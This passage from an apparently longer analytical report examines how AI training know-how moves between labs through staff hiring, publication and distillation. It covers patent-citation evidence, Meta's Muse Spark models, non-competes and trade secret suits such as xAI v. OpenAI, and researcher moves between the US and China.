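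A regional pattern can't show that the engineers who moved carried the knowledge, because engineers in the same valley also meet socially and buy from the same suppliers. Rosenkopf and Almeida (2003) compared pairs of firms and found that the more staff moved between two firms, the more knowledge later flowed between them. They also list alliances, supply relationships and social networks as links between firms. Two firms that exchange staff probably have other links like these, so the staff moves may not explain the knowledge flow.

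Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, followed 28 engineers who had patented for American chip companies and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. The engineers' 82 later patents cited 572 earlier patents. For each cited patent, the researchers picked a control patent that the engineer had not cited, from the same technology class and about the same date. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's old employer significantly more often than the controls did. So the engineers kept building on what they had learned there, though this doesn't show how many of their new colleagues did too.

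Samsung, which the same researchers studied through interviews and company documents, gives some idea of how much time recruits can save. When it entered the memory-chip business in 1983, American and Japanese competitors predicted that it could not produce a 64-kilobit chip within three years. Its engineers mastered the design and production process in six months, but Samsung had licensed that design from the American company Micron, so the recruits deserve only part of the credit. The next chip, at 256 kilobits, is better evidence of what recruits contributed. Ten months later, Samsung's Silicon Valley laboratory, staffed with engineers from IBM, Intel and other firms, had its own design for that chip, which Song and colleagues describe as superior to the one Micron had licensed to Samsung.

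A companion paper, *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), found that hiring brought in more knowledge when the new employer was less tied to its own earlier technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core areas. A lab that recruits from a close rival to do more of what it already does should therefore gain less than one that recruits for something it can't yet do.

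*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) gives the most careful estimate of the size of the effect. Singh and Agrawal took 3,976 American patents, filed between 1981 and 1990, whose inventors later moved to another company. They paired each with a similar patent by an inventor who stayed put, and compared how the recruiting company's citations of the two patents changed after the move. This removes a bias in earlier studies, which arises because companies tend to recruit people whose work already interests them. The recruiting companies in this sample were citing the future recruits' patents more often than the matched ones before anyone moved.

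After the move, the new employer's use of the recruit's earlier inventions roughly tripled. The increase was 202% in the working paper and 219% in the published version (Singh and Agrawal, 2011). The absolute numbers are small, rising from about 1.4 to about 4 citations a year for every 100 of the recruit's earlier patents.

Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier work, and much of the rest came from their close collaborators. The researchers expected the newcomer's personal share to shrink as colleagues picked up the ideas, but it stayed high for years. They point out that a company that depends on one person for a piece of knowledge gives that person bargaining power, so much of the gain may go to the recruit as salary. That fits the pay Meta offered in 2025. A lab could pay a researcher $100 million, get every benefit it hoped for, and still gain only slightly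 more than it spent.

### What patents miss about AI

AI labs seldom patent their training methods, because a patent would publish the method and the lab could rarely tell whether a rival was using it. Research papers from OpenAI and its competitors now also omit most of the details a rival would want.

Even in industries that patent heavily, citations capture only part of the knowledge that employees take with them. They don't record failed experiments or the skill of keeping a large cluster running. Patent examiners add some citations, so the inventor may never have seen the cited work. Researchers can trace only people who patent both before and after a move, which leaves out a recruit who becomes a manager and teaches others. A company that cites a recruit's patents three times as often doesn't necessarily make better products. For AI, by contrast, benchmarks measure the product fairly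 well, but almost nothing public records where its methods came from.

Singh and Agrawal tracked citations for 12 years after each patent application, but many training methods lose most of their value within about a year, so a recruit to an AI lab has much less time to spread what they know. Hiring several colleagues together may partly solve this problem, because the collaborators most likely to use a recruit's ideas arrive at the same time, as the o4-mini researchers from OpenAI did at Meta.

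### Meta's models after the hiring drive

Meta is the closest thing to a test of how much hiring helps an AI lab, because it was clearly behind, recruited dozens of researchers within months, and then released a model that outsiders could evaluate. Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs nine months before Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described Muse Spark as the new team's first model.

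Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's Muse Spark scored 52, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous flagship, had scored 18 on its release a year earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates the new team's improvement, because Muse Spark reasons step by step before answering and Maverick didn't. Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access to the model, but Artificial Analysis ran the benchmarks itself.

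Meta then released three updates in five months. Artificial Analysis occasionally revises its index, and by August it scored the original Muse Spark at 43 instead of 52, so scores in the table are best compared within the same row.

| Month (2026) | Model | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Behind three models |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 9 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5 |
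| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 7 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 |

Rivals improved quickly after April. When Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) appeared in July, the original model was 17 points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) ranked Meta level with xAI for third place among American labs. By September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) ranked the strongest version third overall. Only Meta's partners could use that version, but the generally available one scored 61, tying with models from OpenAI and xAI. Meta had gone from having no reasoning model to near the top in about 14 months.

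The first model's strengths partly match the recruits' experience. Most of the eleven people in Zuckerberg's memo had worked on reasoning models, and Muse Spark came third on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It did less well on agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, and trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on office tasks. But The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here and it's closed source* gives it 42.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which its main rivals scored about 76. That gap would be surprising if the recruits had simply brought OpenAI's reasoning methods with them.

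Among other changes at the same time, Meta planned to invest between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026, about 1.6 to 1.9 times the roughly $72 billion it spent in 2025. This increase can explain little about Muse Spark, which came out barely three months into the year and must have relied mostly on chips bought earlier. It could explain more of the later improvement with Muse Wonder, a larger model from October 2026 that Meta calls the next step on its "scaling ladder". Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results on agentic tasks, though that is the company's own assessment.

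Data may be another cause, given Meta's stake in Scale AI. *Life After Llama* adds that Meta had redesigned its model architecture and presented Muse Spark as proof that the new design worked. Outsiders can't separate these causes because Meta publishes so little. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of Muse Spark 1.1 as undisclosed. The recruits may also have been responsible for the new design and the choice of data, which would make both partly effects of hiring.

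Still, the recruits probably helped Meta, which had no reasoning model five months after DeepSeek published its recipe for one, despite having far more chips than DeepSeek. Meta presumably lacked people who could make the recipe work at its scale, or managers who would give them priority. The hiring drive brought in such people, and putting them in a new division under Wang may have given them that priority.

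### Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had helped build GPT-3, left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. The new company's early progress was good but not spectacular. In December 2021 it published research on models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. That same month DeepMind, which had no comparable group from OpenAI, described Gopher, with 280 billion. OpenAI had described GPT-3, with 175 billion, in a detailed paper in May 2020. Money and chips seem to have mattered more than prior experience in building a model as large as GPT-3.

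Anthropic later caught up, and by September 2026 it had the top two models on Artificial Analysis's index. The founders' knowledge of GPT-3 was years out of date by then, so it cannot directly explain this. Their ability to run a research programme and attract good people probably remained useful. Song and colleagues similarly argue that a firm that hires chip engineers gains their ability to develop further knowledge as well as what they already know. But Anthropic also kept recruiting from OpenAI and raised large sums of money, so its success is a poor measure of what the founders took with them.

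DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a lab can catch up with a rival without hiring its staff. No one who worked on OpenAI's o1 is known to have joined DeepSeek, yet R1 came out four months after the o1 preview. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1.

In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published a reinforcement-learning method for training models on mathematics, which it later used for R1. The most useful thing DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's announcement may have been that this approach was worth a large investment. Google and Alibaba also showed reasoning models before the end of 2024. The simplest explanation for several labs arriving at the same idea within four months is that all of them were already close to it.

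OpenAI suspected another route, and said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied copying reasoning examples from them, though it acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained some text written by AI. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not have copied it through ordinary use. It could still have learned from o1's final answers and from the outputs of earlier models.

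### How labs stay close without hiring

Training knowledge spreads most easily through publication. Google published the transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla ratio, and DeepSeek still describes its methods in far more detail than American labs do. A lab can use these papers without hiring the people who wrote them, as long as its staff can apply the methods.

A developer can learn from a competitor without any contact by sending many questions to the competitor's model and training its own model on the answers, which is usually called distillation. Labs openly do this with their own models. Meta trained its small Muse Ember with the larger Muse Wonder Full, and Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with a score of 36 on the Artificial Analysis index. Distilling a rival's model can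 copy much of its behaviour, but the copier learns little about how the rival ran its clusters or which experiments failed.

Know-how also spreads through shared suppliers. Samsung was the first memory-chip maker to adopt equipment for larger silicon wafers, and the equipment makers gave it full technical support to show that their machines worked. AI labs buy chips from Nvidia and training data from the same few firms, whose staff see what several customers want. These staff may not pass on secrets, but a supplier that has solved a problem for one lab will probably know how to solve it for another.

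Knowledge also spreads through conversation. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) argue that inventors often need direct contact to pass on unwritten knowledge, and that scientists share more with people they know personally. Turnover creates more of these contacts. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic keeps friends at OpenAI, and they may exchange ideas that neither employer would have approved sharing. Anyone measuring how much knowledge moves through hiring would have to decide whether to count these exchanges.

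Together, these channels limit how long any lead can last. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models overall. The index scores roughly match this estimate. In July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tied with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in early March. It also tied with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, although Z.ai has far less computing power and, as far as outsiders know, never recruited a team of reasoning researchers from OpenAI.

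If a rival can catch up in four months anyway, a recruit who closes that gap gives it the equivalent of about 1.4 times the computing power if training efficiency triples every year, or 1.8 times if it grows sixfold. Recruits can bring a longer lead because they know about methods that their old lab hasn't yet put into a released model. If a method stays inside the lab for six months before release, someone who leaves soon after its discovery is up to ten months ahead of the public, which is equivalent to between 2.5 and 4.5 times the computing power. Few recruits would know enough to bring all of that.

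### What the old lab loses

The old lab keeps its code, records and remaining staff, so it loses only the know-how that the person never passed on. Singh and Agrawal quote the economist Herbert Simon's warning that what an organisation retains depends on what people leave behind when they go. They also found that colleagues at the new firm are slow to pick up a recruit's ideas, which suggests that some of the leaver's old colleagues may never have picked them up either.

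Rivals may also imitate a firm's technology sooner when its key staff leave. Song and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Zander and Kogut, which found that turnover of key staff significantly increases the risk of imitation.

Rankings are the only measure available for AI labs, and they show no lasting damage at OpenAI. Nine months after losing ten researchers to Meta, OpenAI was still ahead of Meta on Artificial Analysis's index. In November 2026 its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second. These rankings don't show how good that model would have been if the ten had stayed, though many of the colleagues they left behind had worked on the same projects.

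Losing staff should hurt a small lab more. After losing four co-founders, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026, a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the index. Artificial Analysis placed it among the best models for its size. The lab can evidently still do good work, but the departures may have ended its chance of competing with the largest labs.

### How much of the convergence hiring explains

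The argument that training knowledge spreads mainly through hiring rests on the kind of knowledge that labs protect best. Papers and model outputs reveal ideas and behaviour, but not data recipes, failed experiments or how to keep 100,000 chips working together. Meta could not turn a public recipe into a good reasoning model until it hired people who had built one. Labs also pay enormous sums for such people, which suggests that their knowledge is valuable, since labs can judge a recruit's worth better than outsiders can. However, fear of falling behind may push pay above that worth.

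The case against hiring as the main way training knowledge spreads relies on labs that caught up without recruits from frontier labs. DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, and Z.ai caught up with Meta on a much smaller budget. If knowledge spread mainly through hiring, labs that rarely recruit from the frontier should fall steadily further behind, but the gap in 2026 is only about four months.

Hiring from other labs probably speeds up a rich lab that has fallen behind, and helps labs already near the front less. Most of the basic ideas seem to spread without such hiring. The patent studies support the view that the effect is modest, since even in those studies almost half the gain depended on the recruit personally.

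Better data could test this. Suppose a lab recruits a group of coding specialists from a rival. If hiring matters, the lab's coding scores over the following year should improve more than its scores in other areas, and more than coding scores at labs that recruited nobody. Singh and Agrawal used this method with patents instead of benchmarks. The test would require knowing when each person joined, what they had worked on, and what computing power and data went into each model.

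The study would also have to allow for how labs choose recruits. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM staff, found that the quality of inventors' work affected their chances of moving. A lab that is about to invest heavily in coding will hire coding specialists and buy more chips for coding at the same time. Paid notice periods can help separate the recruits' effect from that of the other investment. If the new employer's models improve in a recruit's specialty before the recruit starts work, something else caused the improvement.

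## What law and company rules prevent

An employer that wants to keep know-how from a rival can delay an employee's move, sue over what the employee took, limit what staff learn, or pay them to stay. Whether it can delay a move depends mostly on where the employee works, because Californian and British law treat the same contract term in opposite ways.

### Non-competes and garden leave

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. California law has made these clauses void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business, and a state law in force since 2024 extends this to contracts signed elsewhere. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco can therefore resign and start at a competitor immediately.

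Most other American states enforce non-competes to some degree. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the national competition regulator, adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all of them. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary. Garden leave instead relies on the person still being an employee. During a paid notice period they do no work but owe the employer the usual duty of loyalty, which rules out working for a rival.

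Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that some DeepMind staff in Britain had six-month non-competes and some senior researchers had year-long ones. DeepMind kept paying some of them while they waited. Google said it used non-competes selectively.

Garden leave of six months to a year removes much of what a rival hopes to gain from a hire. A well-placed leaver might bring a ten-month lead, which six months of leave would cut to four months and a year would eliminate.

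Under its notice periods and non-competes, DeepMind pays salaries to people who do no work, and it probably loses some recruits who refuse to sign. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair over these terms, and he advised people not to sign such contracts. He was working for a competitor that wanted to hire them, but other former staff have also described poor morale.

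In 2023 Britain's Conservative government proposed capping non-compete clauses at three months, but it never legislated for the cap. The plan would not have limited paid notice periods, so a lab could still have paid a researcher to stay idle for a year. In November 2025 the Labour government published options ranging from a cap on length to a complete ban, and it took comments until February 2026.

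The best evidence on how non-competes affect technical staff comes from Michigan, which banned them from 1905 until 1985, when legislators rewrote the state's competition law and repealed the ban, apparently without noticing. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) used patents to follow inventors between employers before and after the change. It compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce non-competes, and accounted for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy.

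Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The drop was larger among inventors with firm-specific skills and among specialists in narrow technical fields. Many people who train frontier models fit this description.

An 8% reduction is small. If OpenAI's departure rate fell by that much, a team of 200 would lose about 62 people over two years instead of 66. The figure probably understates the effect on someone who has signed a one-year clause, because it averages over all inventors, including those without one. However, a clause that only postpones a move affects how current people's knowledge is when they arrive more than how often they change jobs.

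The change also hurt Michigan. In a later study, *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that inventors left for states that didn't enforce non-competes, and that the more influential ones were the most likely to leave. Britain runs the same risk with California, and the ease of moving between London and San Francisco offices increases it.

Non-competes have not obviously helped DeepMind keep people. SignalFire found that DeepMind's two-year retention was about the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic can't use non-competes in California, but its fast-rising shares gave staff a reason to stay.

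### What trade secret law requires

The main federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who acquires the secret by improper means, such as theft or persuading an employee to break a duty of confidence, or who discloses or uses it without permission. Discovering the same method independently is lawful. A court can order someone to stop using a secret and can award damages, which rise if the conduct was wilful and malicious.

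The Act does not let a judge bar someone from taking a job. A judge may attach conditions to the job, but the conditions must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret "and not merely on the information the person knows".

Some states go further and let an employer argue that a former employee can't do a similar job elsewhere without using its secrets, a theory called inevitable disclosure. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that Californian courts reject the theory entirely. An appeals court reasoned in 2002 that the theory would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes. An employer in California therefore has to show that someone acquired, disclosed or used a secret, not just that the person knows it or still has a copy.

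### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

The first major legal test in the AI industry was a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Li sold shares worth about $7 million in the summer of 2025 and quit three days later to join OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI says that Li later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to conceal the theft. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on August 28, accuses him of breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, unlawful access to computer data and fraud.

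Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order five days later. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had to hand over his devices and online accounts for examination and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. He could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information.

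The ban on working was to last only until xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. Li could then have started at a competitor with everything he remembered, though he would still have had a duty not to disclose xAI's secrets.

OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li and says he never worked there. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer had warned that parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself. The FBI was investigating, and Tishler, a commercial litigator who followed the case, explained in remarks republished by her firm, Beck Reed Riden, that prosecutors could use any answers Li gave xAI. If he stayed silent, she said, xAI could ask the civil court to draw conclusions from that.

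The restraining order was provisional and did not decide whether Li had misappropriated anything. His case is separate from xAI's suit against OpenAI, and Lin's rulings in OpenAI's favour did not clear him. She wrote in February 2026 that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees".

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself on September 24, 2025, accusing it of poaching staff in order to get at its secrets. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession that summer. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes what xAI alleged about most of them, and the accusations differ greatly in weight:

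- Li uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account.
- Another engineer copied files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed the company's plans.
- Two people kept work chats on their own devices after leaving and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party.
- One person, already at OpenAI, tried to open an xAI document about data centres and failed.
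- Two people simply left, and xAI did not claim that they had taken anything.

xAI also alleged that a senior finance executive took its data-centre expansion plan to OpenAI, where he managed chip purchases and construction, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. Little of this concerns how to train a model. A plan for new data centres is closer to facts about a run than to know-how, although it could help a rival decide how much to build.

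Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026. She found that xAI's allegations, even if true, described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI, not what OpenAI had done. Two of the employees had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they copied files, but Lin didn't think this showed that the recruiter had encouraged them. The complaint asserted that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems, but she found no facts in it indicating that the recruits had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. She reasoned that holding a company liable without such facts would expose it to legal risk whenever it hired someone who had improperly kept files from a previous job.

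xAI's early success against Li had weakened its case here. Because the restraining order kept him out of OpenAI, he never had the chance to use xAI's files there, as Tishler points out.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to try again. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence, but she refused, saying it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

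The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports xAI's claim that OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training. The claim is surprising because OpenAI had released the first reasoning model. The court never determined whether it was true.

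On June 15, 2026, Judge Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI without leave to amend. She held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Such questions are a routine part of recruitment, as is working out where a candidate would fit best, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a law-firm analysis, one of the two grounds for the decision was that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have thought this meant the recruitment process was confidential.

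The second ground matters more for other labs. Lin held that a company acquires a secret in the legal sense only if it actively seeks it, and OpenAI had only received any secrets Li disclosed. A candidate who volunteers a former employer's method in an interview may be liable, but the interviewers are not liable merely for hearing it. They would still break the law if they knowingly used it.

xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal, and on the same day OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. Lin refused the request on September 30. xAI's claims had failed but were not "objectively specious", Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports, using xAI's newer name. A lab can therefore bring a weak case of this kind without necessarily having to pay the other side's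 lawyers.

### Proving that a rival used a secret

A stronger complaint would also have been hard to support with evidence. In ordinary trade secret cases, the stolen information often shows up in the rival's product. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* gives the example of the software company Autodesk, which sued a competitor whose program had the same oddities and bugs as its own. But a chatbot's answers don't show what learning rate or data mixture its developers chose. The developers' code and training logs would, though a company normally gets access to a rival's records only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

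The obstacle is mostly access, since someone can find a setting in a log without knowing why it works. Mondaq says part of the difficulty is that even the developers don't fully understand how their models work, but that seems less important.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns consumer devices and alleges that secrets were actively taken, which xAI could not show. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* reports claims that a former Apple engineer used a login flaw to download dozens of files after leaving, and that OpenAI interviewers asked candidates to bring "actual parts". OpenAI denies the allegations and has countersued, the two sides have begun exchanging evidence, and Apple now alleges that at least 481 secrets were stolen, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*.

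Lawyers expect more such suits. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the trend to competition for engineers and to the shortage of other legal protection for AI methods. Suits probably discourage people from copying files, because engineers in the field will have heard that Li lost his new job within weeks and came under criminal investigation. Suits do much less to stop researchers from taking what they remember to a new lab.

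### What labs do for themselves

The law does little to stop people from using what they remember from a former employer, so labs try to limit what each person learns. Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that Anthropic shared its training improvements only with the people who needed to know them, so that very few people could leak every secret even if many could leak one. OpenAI had similar rules for its o1 project.

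In the earlier example, where each team member knew a fifth of the recipe, five leavers took 67% of it. If the lab halves what each person knows to a tenth, five leavers take 41%, and a rival has to hire ten to get 65%. Limiting what each person knows makes poaching a team more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and the limit can't apply to the few people who must see everything to run the project.

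Nobody has published a measurement of how much dividing teams slows research. The slowdown could be considerable, judging by the GPT-4.5 project, which depended on close cooperation between teams. Finding the PyTorch bug might have taken longer if fewer people had been allowed to look. Divided teams may also repeat experiments that have already failed elsewhere in the lab.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had also introduced a six-month hold on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a stricter review that required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Google continued to publish a great deal of other research. The hold can preserve a lead of up to six months over a rival that would otherwise have copied the methods at once.

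However, the hold gives rivals more reason to hire a lab's researchers. Competitors can read about a method as soon as the lab publishes it, but during a six-month hold they have to hire someone who knows it. The hold also hurts researchers, whose reputations depend on publications, and former staff told the newspaper that the restrictions had contributed to departures. The policy may therefore reduce the spread of knowledge through papers but increase it through staff moves.

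Access controls and logs work best against copying, since no log records what a person remembers. The person who tried to open xAI's document from OpenAI failed, presumably because xAI had closed the account. In Li's case, xAI's logs seem to have helped build the evidence, but they did not stop the upload, which the company discovered only after he had left. OpenAI added stricter controls in 2025. According to the Financial Times, it moved some of its technology onto computers with no outside connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked unapproved internet connections. Such rules slow down everyone who needs a file or an outside tool.

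Retention pay, such as shares that vest over four years or OpenAI's quarterly bonuses of 2025, gives staff a reason to stay without any legal threat, but most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose OpenAI's bonuses averaged $1 million each for about 1,000 people, a total of $1 billion. At 67% two-year retention, about 330 of them would have left without the bonuses. If the bonuses persuaded half of those to stay, OpenAI paid about $6 million for each person it kept. That may be worth paying for a senior researcher on a frontier model, but it is too much for most engineers.

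Pay no longer gives people a reason to stay once they have received it. Li quit three days after selling his shares, and a rival can compensate a recruit for unvested shares. Competition for new staff also weakens this restraint. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees must stay six months before their first shares vest. This made its offers more attractive, but it reduced what new employees lose by leaving early.

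### What staff may lawfully take

California allows a lab to hire any number of a rival's employees. In *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (Reuters, 2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees was not illegal in California, but that taking and using confidential documents would be a problem for OpenAI.

Employees who leave may also use their general skill and experience in a new job. An engineer who learned at xAI how to keep a large cluster running can do the same at OpenAI, and a researcher can use anything either company has published. Confidentiality agreements can cover more than trade secrets, but a Californian appeals court held in 2020 that one was void, like a non-compete, because it was so broad that it kept someone from working in his field.

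A secret ratio that someone has memorised is as much a trade secret as the same ratio in a stolen file, and the person is not allowed to pass it on. Trade secrets can also include the results of expensive research showing that a process will not work, according to the official comment on the model statute that nearly every American state has adopted.

In practice the law can rarely stop this kind of knowledge from spreading. A researcher who knows that a design failed at OpenAI can argue for a different one at Anthropic without mentioning the failure, and let his new colleagues think he has good judgement. He may not always know whether he is using a secret or his experience. The law protects code and documents well, but it protects specific numbers and recipes mostly in principle and seldom in practice. It leaves people free to use their skill and judgement, which stay useful the longest,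 at a new employer.

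## Staff who move between countries

Staff also take know-how abroad, where their former employers have less legal reach. Governments worry about this loss too. The best public data are on DeepSeek, whose success in early 2025 raised the question of whether its researchers had learned their skills in the United States. Most had not, and very few are known to have worked at an American frontier lab.

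### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

The data come from two studies published by the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, listed the 223 people credited on five papers DeepSeek had released since January 2024. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records authors' institutions. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers, which added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4.

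| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Most of the authors with American experience had gone back. Of the 49 in the first study, at most 15 were still at a US institution in 2025. Their stays were usually short, with 31 spending one year in the United States, nine spending two to four years, and nine spending five or more. Those who had stayed five or more years were about as likely to still be there (three of nine) as the others (12 of 40). The update found the same pattern. Of the authors who had worked or studied abroad, 70.3% ended up in China, and the length of their time in the United States didn't predict whether they returned.

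Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. Their data can't show how common this is, because they looked only at people who had contributed to a Chinese company's papers, most of whom will be in China however many other researchers stay in the US. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, instead tracked 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

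Among 100 established researchers, there were fewer than two moves to China a year, while OpenAI loses 14% to 20% of its staff a year to all destinations. Younger researchers with temporary visas may leave more often. The Carnegie Endowment also sees signs, in limited data, that the United States is attracting fewer talented Chinese researchers.

### What the affiliation data can't show

OpenAlex probably confuses some DeepSeek engineers with other scientists who have the same name. The 2025 study links 49 authors to 65 American institutions, including Pfizer, a cancer centre and a maker of fuel cells. It places one author at Boston Children's Hospital at the time of the study, an unlikely employer for someone who builds language models for DeepSeek. It also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although published accounts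 describe a career in China.

Such mistakes mostly add foreign experience that the engineers never had, so the share who never left China is probably higher than the studies suggest. It may be higher still because ten authors in the first study had an OpenAlex profile but no listed institution. They had published very little, so they were probably junior staff, possibly fresh graduates of Chinese universities.

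There is also an error in the other direction, because OpenAlex records people's jobs only through their publications. Someone who spent two years at OpenAI without publishing would have no record of that job in the catalogue. The list of American institutions includes Google once and omits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but this doesn't prove that nobody at DeepSeek had worked at those three companies. Few probably had, because journalists would have been keen to report it.

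Even a correct affiliation seldom shows whether someone worked on a frontier training run. Most of the 65 institutions are universities, where a visiting student can learn how to design experiments and write papers but not how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together. A person linked to Google might have worked on maps or advertising. The studies therefore measure how many DeepSeek researchers had contact with American science, not how many had training know-how that an American lab wanted to keep.

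### From American labs to Chinese companies

Several people who did work at frontier labs have moved to Chinese companies, and their new employers gave some of them very senior jobs.

| Person | From | To | Work at the new company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang Lu | Google | ByteDance, February 2024 | Led research on video generation; later left for Apple |
| Wu Yonghui | Google DeepMind | ByteDance, February 2025 | Leads foundational research |
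| Qiao Siyuan | Google DeepMind | ByteDance, 2025 | Language models; left for Meta by November 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Tencent, December 2025 | Chief AI scientist |
| Tian Yonglong | OpenAI | Tencent, July 2026 | Models that handle images and text |

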